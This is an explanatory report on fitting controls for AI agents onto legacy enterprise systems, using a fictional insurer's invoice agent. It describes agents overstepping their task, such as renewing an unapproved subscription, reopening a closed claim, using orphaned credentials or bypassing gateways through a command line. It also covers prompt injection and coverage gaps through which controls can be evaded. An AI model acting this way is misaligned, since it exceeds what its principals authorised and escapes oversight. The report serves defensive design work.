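# Retrofitting AI agent safeguards onto existing enterprise systems

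## Old systems, AI agents and controls added later

Most large organisations run on computer systems that they installed years or decades ago and have added to ever since. Engineers call these brownfield systems, a term from town planning, where a brownfield site is land with old foundations and pipes still in it. Anything new must fit around the system's old parts and whatever depends on them.

Many of these organisations now want to use AI agents in their old systems. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence. For example, it might read an invoice, look up the supplier and enter a payment. Few organisations can rewrite their old systems to suit an agent, so they have to fit the controls on the agent around what already exists. This is a retrofit, the addition of a control to a system designed and deployed without one.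 Computer security has already been through several large retrofits, including zero trust, multi-factor authentication and network segmentation, which have left a long record.

### The parts of a brownfield system

The oldest part of an enterprise system is often a mainframe, a large central computer that processes payments, policies or tax records in bulk. Staff traditionally worked on it through a terminal, a screen of text with fields to fill in, and today they usually use a PC program that imitates one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to modernise. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 most pressing cases, which are 23 to 60 years old. Both Treasury systems on the list run on assembly code and on COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and fewer and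 fewer people can maintain either.

The mainframe runs alongside other systems that are newer but still old. A shared file server holds documents in folders that whole departments can open. A directory is the central list of accounts, groups and machines that other systems check when somebody logs in, so a mistake in it can lock out an entire company. Service accounts are logins for software. Several programs often share one account, which frequently has no named owner and may keep the same password for years. An administrator who changes the password may find out which programs depended on it only when they stop working.

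Old systems also include software from outside vendors that the customer can configure but not alter, perhaps because the vendor keeps the source code or has gone out of business. Factories, water companies and hospitals also have industrial equipment, such as controllers for pumps and presses, with working lives of decades. Many of these controllers will carry out any command that arrives over the local network. This is an example of ambient access, which comes from being on a network or machine, without a check of the particular request. Old systems have a great deal of it because their designers assumed that anybody who could reach the machine had already passed a locked door or a login somewhere else. That assumption was fairly sensible when the only way in was a cable inside the building.

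### Why organisations keep them

Officials usually count "legacy" systems, a narrower category than brownfield systems. South Australia's government calls a product legacy if it has reached the end of its life or lost vendor support and also meets a second condition, such as being impractical for its owner to update or no longer justifying its cost. A brownfield system may contain plenty of newer software that doesn't fit this definition.

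The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) found that 195 of 812 applications (24%) across nine agencies were legacy by that definition. The agencies classed 148 of the 195 as key business applications, and at three agencies every key business application was legacy. These figures are rough because the agencies supplied the data, the auditors did not verify it, and some agencies kept incomplete inventories.

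Agencies said that shortages of staff and money, the complexity of the systems and other priorities stood in the way of replacement. Ten of the 18 agencies in the auditors' survey could estimate the cost of upgrading or replacing their old systems, which came to A$435 million. An agency also cannot upgrade an operating system while an application it needs runs only on the old version. The state's Department for Child Protection still manages its cases on a system from 2009 that is past the end of its support period. Staff enter data twice and keep supplementary systems to make up for its limits. The department has begun a replacement programme, but caseworkers need the old system every day until the new one is ready.

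The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that public bodies fund new programmes more readily than the upkeep of existing systems. It estimated that legacy technology made up 28% of central government systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier.

Replacing an old system is also risky, which may be why some managers leave working systems alone. The US government has a central fund for upgrading old federal systems, and GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) covers the 68 projects that had received money from it by June 2025. Agencies had cancelled seven. Six of the completed projects were supposed to save money, but four saved less than expected or were on course to, partly because moving off the old system cost more than planned. Of ten critical systems that GAO singled out in 2019, agencies had finished modernising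 three by February 2025.

In the meantime, owners protect their existing systems. The Audit Office of South Australia examined systems at ten agencies and found that half were relying on extended vendor support to get critical patches for old operating systems. Agencies also separated machines they could not yet upgrade from the rest of the network. But the responsible minister writes in the foreword to the UK's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) that modern security measures often cannot defend the government's legacy systems.

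### What an AI agent does differently

An AI model by itself only produces output, usually text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that connects it to its instructions, tools and working environment. The harness gives the model a task, runs whatever tool the model selects, and returns the result so that the model can choose the next step. Nobody writes out the sequence of steps in advance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes this loop and notes that an agent may repeat it several times, fetching more data as it goes.

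OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) shows why that matters with a hypothetical example in which an employee, a conventional program and an agent do the same invoice job. All three handle a routine invoice in much the same way. Then a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. The employee sees that renewing it is a new commitment and asks a superior. The program stops because no rule covers the case. The agent may reason that a renewal would help it finish the job, and try to pay. If the supplier is approved and the sum is under the limit, every individual check passes, even though nobody authorised the company to sign a contract. OpenAI sells agents, but the difficulty is real, because permission to use a payment system is different from permission to make a particular payment.

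Agents also take instructions from what they read. A conventional invoice program treats the words on an invoice as data, but an agent interprets them. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a document or message that the agent will open, a technique known as prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

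In a longer scenario from the same guidance, an organisation saves trouble by giving a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because every entry carries the name of a trusted agent.

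### Identify, limit, record, stop

Safeguards on an agent serve four purposes, one of which is to identify it. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the user it is acting for. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, because an attacker who steals a key shared by several agents can impersonate any of them.

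Limiting the agent means giving it only the access its task requires. This needs an enforcement point, where a control can check a request and refuse it before it takes effect. An enforcement point that requests must pass through to reach one or more systems is called a gateway. Telling the model in its instructions what it must not do is no substitute, and OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. For actions with serious or irreversible effects, the Australian guidance calls for a person's approval beforehand, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it.

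The record has to connect the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and what changed. Otherwise an investigator may know that somebody altered a claim but not who authorized it.

Stopping an agent takes two separate operations, ending its task and revoking its credentials. As OpenAI explains, another service may still accept the agent's access token after the task ends, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way.

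*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters advising the US government on securing AI agents widely agreed that basic security principles still apply and that organisations will have to adapt them. If that is right, the history of fitting those principles onto old systems is worth knowing.

### Three earlier retrofits

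Zero trust is a security design that checks each request for access and grants none on the basis of network location. It replaces an older design in which a company defended the edge of its network and largely trusted whatever was inside. A zero-trust system checks who is asking, from what device and for which resource, whether the request comes from head office or a café. Many old systems check a password once and then accept anything sent over that connection for the rest of the day. Their owners must either change them to check every request, or put a gateway in front to do the checking and close the other ways in. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents' requests checked in the same way, with identity and permission decided centrally for each one.

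Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone, a physical key or a fingerprint. This changes the login step, where some old mail protocols and terminal programs have fields only for a name and a password. Service accounts raise a different problem because they are used by programs, which have no phone or fingerprint. The owner has to give the program another kind of credential or exempt it from MFA.

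Segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. This usually takes firewalls between the parts and a list of the connections each firewall will allow. The old machine can often stay unchanged, which makes segmentation attractive for equipment that nobody can patch. The owner needs to know which machines exchange data with each other, including for forgotten jobs that run only once a quarter. Cautious owners begin in observe-only mode, in which the firewalls record the connections they would have blocked but let them through.

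Retrofits of this kind are rarely complete, and a few terms help describe what they miss. Coverage is the share of users, systems or routes to which a control applies, where a route is any way of reaching a system or its data, including old protocols, shared accounts and screens. It matters which of the three is counted, because a company could require MFA of every employee and still have hundreds of service accounts that log in with a password alone. An exception is a recorded permission for a user, system or route to stay outside a control. A fallback path is an older or weaker way in that still works after a stronger control is added, whether or not anybody recorded it.

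### An insurer's invoice agent

A fictional regional insurer pays garages, builders and doctors for work on its customers' claims, and it wants an agent to process their invoices. A clerk now does this in four systems, and the agent will have to use the same four.

- Invoices arrive in a cloud email service. This is the modern part. The service can give the agent an identity of its own, restrict it to one mailbox and log what it opens.
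- Photographs, repair estimates and policy documents are on a shared file server. The agent needs a handful of files for each invoice, but the server grants access by folder, and the claims folder also contains years of medical reports.
- The claims themselves are in a database from the 1990s. All software reaches it through one service account, which the customer website and the nightly reports use too. The account can change any claim, and the database logs only the account's name.
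- Payments go out from a mainframe that has no interface for other programs. The agent must open a terminal screen, read the text and type into the fields as the clerk does.

Suppose a garage sends an invoice for a claim that the insurer closed last month. A fixed program would reject it, and the clerk would telephone the claims handler. The agent, instructed to get valid invoices paid, might reopen the claim in the database and continue to the payment screen, and the service account's permissions would allow it. Even good controls on the email service would not prevent this, because the damage happens two systems later. An investigator who checked the database log would find only the name of the service account, and could not tell whether the agent or the website had made the change. If the insurer disabled that account to stop the agent, the website and the nightly reports would stop working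 too.

The insurer cannot replace the database or the mainframe this year, and probably not next year either, so it will have to put controls around them. Organisations have spent many years adding zero trust, MFA and segmentation to similar systems. Judging by that experience, how long will it take to bring agents under control, and what will the controls miss?

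## How agent controls attach to systems that cannot be rewritten

Suppose a clerk at the insurer asks the agent to pay a garage £1,840 for repairs on an open claim. To make the payment, the agent has to log in, call a tool and send a request over the network to a system that accepts or rejects it. The insurer can add a check at any of these steps, even if it can't change the old system at the end. But the information available to a check varies greatly between steps. For example, a login check receives a name and a destination system, but not which garage the money is for.

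### Guidance, much of it in draft

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance of May 2026 is finished, but it is advice, not a technical standard. The NIST paper by Booth and colleagues is a draft that consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The draft drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, hopes to follow it with a practical demonstration, but is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

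Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They work for six technology companies, including OpenAI and Okta, and wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. This brings it closer to becoming a standard, but it isn't one yet.

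The proposal reuses existing web standards. Riggs and colleagues, who summarised public comments for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. But Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* found that the most common position in the filings was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a separate one. Reusing existing standards suits modern systems better than old ones. Apart from some advice on passing credentials along, Kasselman and colleagues leave out communication within and between tools and services, which is where the insurer's database and mainframe are.

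### A separate identity

An identity provider is a service that checks logins for many systems and sends each one a signed statement of who has logged in. Many companies already have one for their staff. To extend it to agents, Kasselman and colleagues would give each agent exactly one identifier and a short-lived cryptographic credential, which proves that the program presenting the identifier controls it. The Australian Signals Directorate adds a registry of approved agents. Systems refuse any agent or key missing from it, and staff periodically compare the registry with the agents running.

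Employees in a hurry simply give an agent their own password or run it on a laptop under their own account, as NIST's *Back to the Future* describes. The agent can then do whatever the employee can, and the logs list both the agent's and the employee's actions under the employee's name.

The identity provider receives the agent's name, the system it wants to use and perhaps some details of the machine, but nothing about what the agent does after logging in. It also works only with systems that accept its signed statements. The insurer's email service accepts them, but the insurer's 1990s database has its own list of usernames. For such systems, Kasselman and colleagues describe how an agent can exchange its modern credential for one that the legacy system accepts. The agent can then log in, but if the second credential is the password of a shared service account, the legacy system does not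 receive the agent's own identity.

Some logins bypass the identity provider. NIST warns that an agent trying to finish its task may find an orphaned credential, one that nobody manages any more, and use it to gain more access.

### From a login to a particular task

OpenAI's invoice agent has a valid credential throughout its attempt to renew the subscription. The credential shows which program is making the request and that it may use the payment system, but not whether the renewal was part of the job.

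OpenAI recommends that the company's systems create a task token when the clerk starts the job. The token ties together the clerk, the running agent and a permitted purpose. The harness exchanges it for a narrower, short-lived credential for a specific resource and action. The company can refuse the exchange before the agent holds anything it could misuse.

Kasselman and colleagues build something similar from OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access on a person's behalf. Their access token has one field for the agent and another for the user, so the destination system receives both names. Services behind a tool can exchange the access token for a transaction token, which also fixes details such as the amount, so someone who steals a transaction token for £1,840 can't use it to pay £18,400.

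For the insurer, the narrow credential might cover one payment of up to £1,840 to this garage on this claim. A subscription renewal would match neither the payee nor the claim, so the exchange would fail or go to a person for approval. But a token for "processing invoices" might let the renewal through, because a renewal notice looks like an invoice. Somebody has to turn each request into exact limits, which is probably the hardest part of the scheme, and Kasselman and colleagues leave it out of scope. If a model sets the limits, its mistakes end up in the token, and if a person sets them, the agent saves less work.

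A short lifetime matters because permissions become outdated. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and adds a scheduling component from another supplier. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions, so the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time.

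When an agent requests more than its token allows, the usual response is to ask a person for approval. Kasselman and colleagues require a verifiable grant from the server that issues the tokens, and don't accept a click in the agent's own window as authorisation. NIST is concerned about the number of requests, because people who get too many start to click "allow" without reading them.

These controls require a system that can read a token. A mainframe login screen can't, so software in front of it has to check the token and then log in with a username and password.

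### Keeping the old password from the agent

A credential broker keeps the old password in an encrypted store, often called a vault. When the harness asks for a connection to the claims database, the broker checks the agent's identity and task, logs in with the service account and hands back an open connection. The password never enters the text that the model works from. Kasselman and colleagues make this an absolute requirement, because an attacker could otherwise plant an instruction that gets the model to reveal the password.

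Brokers suit old systems because they require little from those systems beyond the existing login. The broker records which agent requested access to which system, when and for what task. It doesn't record what the agent then did unless it also relays the traffic.

The insurer's website and nightly reports still keep their own copies of the password, perhaps in a configuration file, and anyone who finds a copy can use it. The broker could change the password after every use, which would make a stolen copy useless but would also lock out the website.

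A separate database account for the agent would be much better, and the insurer should find out whether it can have one before buying anything. It sometimes can't, for instance when a vendor's program does all the permission checks itself and connects every user through a single database login.

### The tool gateway and the Model Context Protocol

A tool gateway can check both what is being requested and who is requesting it. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI agents to applications and data. A program called an MCP server stands in front of an application and publishes a list of named tools, such as one that finds a claim and one that adds a note to it. The harness fetches the list and gives it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the harness sends the server a call with the tool's name and the details. Anthropic's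 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's development kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, after quadrupling over the year. The protocol is clearly widespread, though downloads don't measure the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

Because the calls share a format, a company can send them all through one gateway and decide there which to allow. The current Model Context Protocol specification, final since 28 July 2026, makes this easier by putting the kind of request and the name of the tool in headers, which are short labels at the top of the message. A gateway can now use a header to decide where to send a call, whereas before it might have had to inspect the contents of the traffic (announcement, Model Context Protocol, 2026).

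Request headers don't prove who is calling. The Model Context Protocol now recommends that clients identify themselves on every request, but in the published example the identification is just a name and version number that the client supplies. Proof has to come from an OAuth token or something similar. The protocol also forbids clients from using credentials issued by one authorisation server with another.

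How much a gateway can check depends on how the tools are defined. If the claims server has separate tools for reading a claim and reopening it, the gateway can allow reading and block reopening by tool name. If it has a single tool that runs any database query, the name is almost useless for this, so the gateway has to interpret each query.

OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector write access, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. It also advises companies to test tools in combination. A tool that reads medical reports and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can leak the reports.

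To use a gateway like this with an old system, somebody has to write an MCP server for it and give that server its own login. The agent's identity often disappears at this point. Kasselman and colleagues explain that intermediaries such as gateways often end the encrypted connection from the agent and open a new one to the system behind, which then authenticates the intermediary rather than the agent. A modern system can still identify the agent by reading a signed identity inside the message, but an old database probably can't.

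If the MCP server has more access than the person who started the job, that person may be able to use the server to do things they couldn't do themselves, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. A gateway also can't control calls that bypass it. For example, an agent that can run commands on its own machine might connect directly to the database.

### Wrappers and database proxies

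A wrapper is a new program that offers a few fixed operations on an old system and translates each into input the old system accepts. The insurer's wrapper might let an agent look up a claim, list its documents and record an invoice, but not reopen a claim. It can also apply rules that the database lacks, such as refusing an invoice that exceeds the repair estimate. An MCP server can be a wrapper if its author designs it that way, but it can also pass on whatever the application allows.

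Whoever writes the wrapper has to understand the old system. They may have to discover, for example, that status 7 means "closed" except on claims from a firm the insurer bought in 2003. The wrapper covers only the programs that use it, so the website can still reopen claims through the service account.

A database proxy requires less knowledge of the business. It relays traffic between the agent and the database and inspects each command. It can allow commands that read data and block commands that delete it. It can also log the agent's name with each command, which the database can't do for a shared account. But the proxy has to support the database's network protocol, and a database from the 1990s may use one that no current proxy supports.

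The proxy has no information about why the agent sent a command. A claims handler often has good reason to set a claim's status to open, and this agent should not do so for this invoice, but both would send the same command. Stored procedures, which are small programs kept inside the database, give the proxy even less information, because a command that runs one contains the procedure's name but not the list of records it will change.

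### The sandbox and outgoing traffic

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can use. OpenAI points out that a harness doesn't provide this isolation by itself. A sandbox requires nothing from the old systems, so it works as well with a mainframe as with a cloud service.

A control that works on files, processes and connections has no information about claims or payments, so it can't catch a harmful action that uses access the agent is supposed to have. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The directorate and its partner agencies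 recommend isolating agents where they can't write to logs, which would have preserved the evidence in this case.

Limits on outgoing traffic control which addresses the agent can contact. The insurer might let the sandbox connect only to the model provider, the email service and the tool gateway. Then the agent can't connect directly to the database even if it finds the password. OpenAI notes that without such a limit, an agent with a command line can get around higher-level controls.

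A traffic control can record the destination and the amount of data, but it can inspect the contents only if it decrypts them. It would block an upload to an unknown website, but probably not an email to the garage with somebody's medical report attached, because the agent has to be able to email garages. The model provider is also on the permitted list, and the harness may send it anything the agent reads.

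### Rules inside the old system

OpenAI advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A payment limit in the mainframe applies to the agent, the clerk and a thief with the clerk's password, whichever route they use. It also checks the actual transaction and the current data, whereas a gateway can check only the request. Payment systems may well have such rules already, such as a limit on each payment, a check for duplicates or a second person's approval for large sums.

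The mainframe's existing limits were designed for human users, though. If a clerk can type 40 payments an hour, a limit of £5,000 on each also caps the possible loss at £200,000 an hour. An agent may work several times faster, and the old rule doesn't account for that. The mainframe also has no information about the agent's task, so it would accept the subscription renewal. The insurer could add a limit on the hourly total if it still has somebody who can safely change the program. Otherwise, it has to put the limit in a gateway or wrapper, where it won't apply to payments made through other routes.

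### One invoice in four systems

In this example, the insurer has set up everything above except new rules in the old systems, and the clerk has just asked the agent to pay the £1,840.

Agent controls are easy to attach to the email service. The agent presents its own identity and a token that lets it read one mailbox. The service checks each request and logs that the agent opened the garage's message on the clerk's behalf. It can't detect a planted instruction in the message, so the agent may still be misled about what to do next.

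The agent needs the repair estimate from the file server. It can have its own account in the company directory, so its activity can be logged under its own name. But its permission for the claims folder also covers the medical reports. A tool behind the gateway could take a claim number and return only estimates if the file names or an index distinguish them. If the files have names like "scan0042" and there is no index, the tool would have to open each file to tell an estimate from a medical report.

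The agent records the invoice in the claims database by calling the wrapper, which gets a connection from the broker under the shared service account. Kasselman and colleagues want every audit record to include the agent, the user it is acting for, the action and an identifier that links the record to the rest of the task. The wrapper can log all of that, but the database still logs only the service account's name. An investigator can match the two logs by time and claim number, but a change with no matching wrapper entry might have come from the website, the nightly reports or an agent that bypassed the wrapper.

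The database also can't block an action for the agent alone. The agent and the website share a service account, which is allowed to reopen claims because the website needs to, and the database can't distinguish the agent's requests from the website's. Any check on an individual action has to happen in the wrapper.

The mainframe is the worst case. Suppose the agent's only tools are "type text" and "press key". It enters the payee and the amount over several screens, pressing Enter after each. Pressing Enter on the last screen makes the payment, but the gateway receives the same call as it did for each earlier Enter. A gateway that looks only at the tool's name and arguments therefore can't check the payment. To do that, it would have to track which screen is showing and what is in the fields, and the insurer would in effect be building a wrapper.

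The guidance differs on whether the agent should get this far. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and payments and a folder of medical reports don't easily fit that limit. OpenAI would let routine invoices proceed and require approval for new commitments. OpenAI sells agents, while the agencies don't bear the cost of work that stays manual. For this mainframe the stricter advice seems right, at least while the agent can type anything into it. The agent could fill in the screens and leave the clerk to press the last key.

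### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Ending a task and revoking credentials are separate operations, and either can leave something running. If another service holds a token with ten minutes left and doesn't check for revocation, it can keep using the token until it expires. A system that checked the password this morning may leave the agent's session open all day. So the insurer needs to check afterwards what is still running.

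Kasselman and colleagues describe two remedies. Credentials can expire so quickly that revoking them hardly matters, and systems can subscribe to security notices that trigger them to end a session or discard a stored permission. Old systems usually cannot receive such notices, so somebody at the insurer would have to deal with each system separately.

| System | How to withdraw the agent's access | What may remain |
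|---|---|---|
| Email service | Revoke the agent's tokens and disable its identity | Messages it has already sent |
| File server | Disable its directory account and close its connections | Copies of files it has already read |
| Claims database | Block it at the broker and close its connections, since changing the password would also stop the website | Changes to claims, with only the service account's name on them |
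| Mainframe | End the terminal session and disable the login it used | Payments waiting for the overnight run |

The case in the last row could be the most expensive. If the mainframe sends out payments in one batch at night, a payment the agent entered at ten in the morning will still go out after the insurer has stopped the agent and disabled its login, unless someone finds it and removes it by hand. Finding it is easier if the agent has its own mainframe login, because staff can then list what it entered. If the agent used the clerk's login, staff have to separate its payments from the clerk's.

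### Existing screens or new interfaces

An organisation can let an agent work through the screens its staff use or build a new interface for it, and there are reasonable arguments for each.

The main argument for having an agent work through existing screens is that they often validate input. In many old systems, the program that displays a screen also checks what the user enters. It may reject a claim number that doesn't exist, or a repair date before the policy began. An agent that types into the screen gets the same checks as a clerk. A new interface that writes straight to the records can skip those checks, and its builders may not know they exist. Using the screens also requires no change to the mainframe, which matters when hardly anyone can maintain it.

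The existing system's rules mostly catch mistakes by honest staff. They test whether a payment is well formed, so an unwanted subscription renewal can pass. The designers could rely on a clerk who noticed something odd to phone a colleague, so they didn't have to build that step into the program. The screens may also give the agent far more access than it needs, because a login for entering payments might lead through the same menu to changing a supplier's bank details.

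A new interface can leave those operations out. It gives each remaining operation a name and exact inputs, so a gateway can check each request against the task before the system acts on it. The Australian Signals Directorate lists restricted interfaces among the ways to limit a new agent, but it offers no measurements of how well they work. The interface also adds risk, because it is another route into the system, it probably needs a powerful account behind it, and its own rules may be wrong.

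Particular mistakes show the difference better than general arguments:

- If the agent enters a claim number that doesn't exist, the old screen rejects it. A new interface does so only if somebody copied the rule or the interface calls the old program that contains it.
- If the agent tries to renew the subscription, the screen accepts a valid supplier and amount. An interface that requires an open claim and a matching repair estimate refuses.
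- If a planted instruction tells the agent to change the garage's bank details, the screen allows it wherever the login does. The interface has no such operation.
- If the agent misreads £1,840 as £1,480, both accept it, unless the interface compares the amount with the invoice or the estimate.

The right approach depends on where the validation rules are. If they are in a separate program beneath the screens, a new interface can call that program and keep them. If they are mixed in with the screens, the insurer can build a wrapper that operates the screens. The agent would ask the wrapper to pay a particular invoice, and the wrapper would check the request, type a fixed sequence of keys, and compare the screen with the request before pressing the last key. This keeps the old validation and gives the gateway a named action to check. The wrapper will break when somebody rearranges a screen,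 and it should then stop and call a person instead of guessing.

For payments, the wrapper seems clearly better than giving a model unrestricted use of the screens. Unrestricted use is easier to defend for lookups, as long as the login is read-only and the data isn't sensitive. Once the wrapper works, the insurer would also have to remove the agent's own terminal access, because otherwise the agent could still enter a payment directly and bypass the wrapper's checks.

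## What incomplete coverage protects, in models and numbers

Removing the agent's own terminal access applies a general principle called complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to everything it protects. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments that AI agents cannot break, credits the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). "Every access" includes unusual ones, such as maintenance sessions and the restart after a crash.

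*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies the principle of complete mediation to agents. It allows several enforcement points, as long as together they check every action that matters for security and nothing can bypass them. The requirement is the same whether a bad request comes from an attacker, a model's mistake or a model with aims of its own. Three of the 11 real attacks in the paper broke complete mediation. Others got past a check that had the wrong rule. For example, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running one network-testing command, which was enough to leak secret keys.

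Few brownfield systems achieve complete mediation, so their owners usually have only a coverage figure, such as 99%. How much protection that coverage provides depends on which routes are uncovered and whether anybody is looking for them.

### The lowest part of the wall

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, describes three ways a city's safety could depend on its walls. In the first, safety depends on the builders' total effort, so extra work anywhere helps. In the second, the weakest-link model, the wall varies in height and only its lowest point matters, so work anywhere else is wasted. Safety then depends on the smallest effort, min(x₁, x₂, …), where each x is one builder's effort. In the third, there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

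A company's routes resemble the uneven wall when they all lead to the same data. Successive controls on a single route, such as a credential broker followed by a wrapper, are closer to the case with several walls.

Varian, an economist, is mainly interested in who does the work. A team gains nothing by making its safeguards stronger than its neighbour's, so every team settles at or below the level that suits the team with the least to gain relative to its costs. At the insurer, this is probably the mainframe team, which has hardly anyone who can safely change the program. Adding teams weakens protection if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

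### The chance of an open route

The weakest-link model explains why a single open route matters, but not how likely one is. Let c be the probability that a route is covered, meaning that it has a working control, and assume that routes are independent, so the state of one gives no information about another. The chance that two routes are both covered is c × c, and the chance that all n are covered is cⁿ. The chance that at least one is open is 1 − cⁿ.

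For 200 routes and 99% coverage, cⁿ is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one open route is about 87%.

| Coverage, by route | 10 routes | 50 routes | 200 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

To get the chance below 5% for 200 routes, the owner would need coverage of about 99.97%.

The 87% is the chance that an open route exists, not the chance of a breach. For a breach, somebody also has to find the route, have a use for it and get something valuable through it before anyone intervenes.

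The formula also applies only when nobody has checked every route. If auditors examine all 200 routes and find controls on 198, two are certainly open, and what matters is which two. But if a new agent will use 200 routes in a company where spot checks suggest 99% coverage, the formula gives a reasonable first estimate.

Coverage figures depend heavily on what is counted. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists 59 paths from an agent to the rest of an experimental operating system. The system's gateway handles 46 of them, seven touch nothing that needs protection, and six reach real resources without a check. The gateway therefore covers 88% of the 52 paths that matter, but only 8 of the 14 low-level system calls among them, or 57%. In the paper's first version, Son claimed 123 paths, all covered, but replaced that claim after rebuilding the test. Counting paths will probably be harder for an insurer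 with a database from the 1990s than it was for Son, who developed the new system being counted.

### Controls that every path must pass

A few well-placed controls can protect more than many scattered ones. Suppose an attacker has taken over the insurer's agent and wants to make a payment without going through the wrapper. The attacker's possible routes form a graph, with a dot for each system and an arrow wherever control of one system could lead to control of the next, perhaps because a clerk opens a file the agent has altered.

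- Three arrows lead from the agent to the email service, the file server and the claims database.
- Each of those three has an arrow to the clerks' PCs and another to the administrators' PCs, which makes six.
- Both groups of PCs have an arrow to a terminal server, the machine that handles mainframe sessions.
- One arrow leads from the terminal server to the mainframe.

This graph has 12 arrows and six paths from the agent to the mainframe. Each path uses only four arrows, so the insurer could block the other eight, two-thirds of the total, and still leave a way through. Blocking the last arrow would close all six paths. A cut is a set of arrows whose removal separates the start from the target, and a minimum cut is the smallest such set. Here the minimum cut is that last arrow. The insurer can't remove it, because the clerks need the mainframe, but it can put an enforcement point there and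 check each payment.

This works only if the graph is complete. If the administrators' PCs also have a forgotten maintenance line straight to the mainframe, the minimum cut grows to two arrows, and a control at the terminal server leaves that path open.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses a game in which an attacker moves along such paths and a defender chooses where to guard. The defender does best by guarding a minimum cut. A defender who can check only one point on a path should pick the one closest to the target, which fits OpenAI's advice to put controls near the effect they limit.

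*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied a related method to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The concern was an attacker who takes over one machine, uses the accounts logged in there to take over others, and repeats. The software looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would separate large parts of the graph, and an administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion. With a few hours of an administrator's time, it identified changes that left 96% fewer machines from which an attacker could reach a large part of the organisation. Some changes were ordinary, such as removing privileges that people had kept from an old job.

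That result comes from one organisation, and the researchers measured it on a graph, not against real attackers. But *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) reports a similar result. Choosing what to protect by its effect on what an attacker could reach worked better than starting with the weakest machines.

### How much blocking breaks up a network

Finding a minimum cut requires a map of the network. An owner without one may block connections wherever it is easy, which is roughly like blocking them at random. Suppose each machine in a large random network can reach k others on average. If the owner blocks a share b of the links, an intruder on one machine can move directly to about (1 − b)k others. The intruder can keep spreading while this number is above 1. The large connected part of the network breaks up only when (1 − b)k falls below 1, so b must exceed 1 − 1/k.

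For k = 20, the threshold is 95%. *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume, 2009) gives the proofs, which rely on approximations for very large networks. The result applies to networks where the number of links per machine varies randomly around an average. If every machine had exactly 20 links, one would lead back to where the intruder came from, leaving 19 onward links and a threshold of 1 − 1/19, or 94.7%.

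Blocking links just below the threshold still leaves much of the network connected. If m is the average number of links each machine has left, the connected share S of a random network satisfies S = 1 − e^(−mS). Blocking 90% of the links leaves m = 2, and about 80% of the machines are still connected to each other. Blocking 94% leaves about 31% connected. At 97% there is no large connected part, and an intruder who starts on a random machine can reach 1.5 others on average.

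Blocking 90% still has some value because it lengthens the intruder's path. By a rough estimate, it raises the distance between two machines in a network of 10,000 from three steps to 13. Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014) argue in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* that an attacker who has to pass through more machines is more likely to be caught. A later section covers simulations of segmentation, which use more realistic networks.

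Most company networks have hubs, a few machines with far more connections than the rest. Hagberg and colleagues studied logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. On a typical working day, about 9,000 of the 10,000 computers had a single user, and a few had more than 1,000 users.

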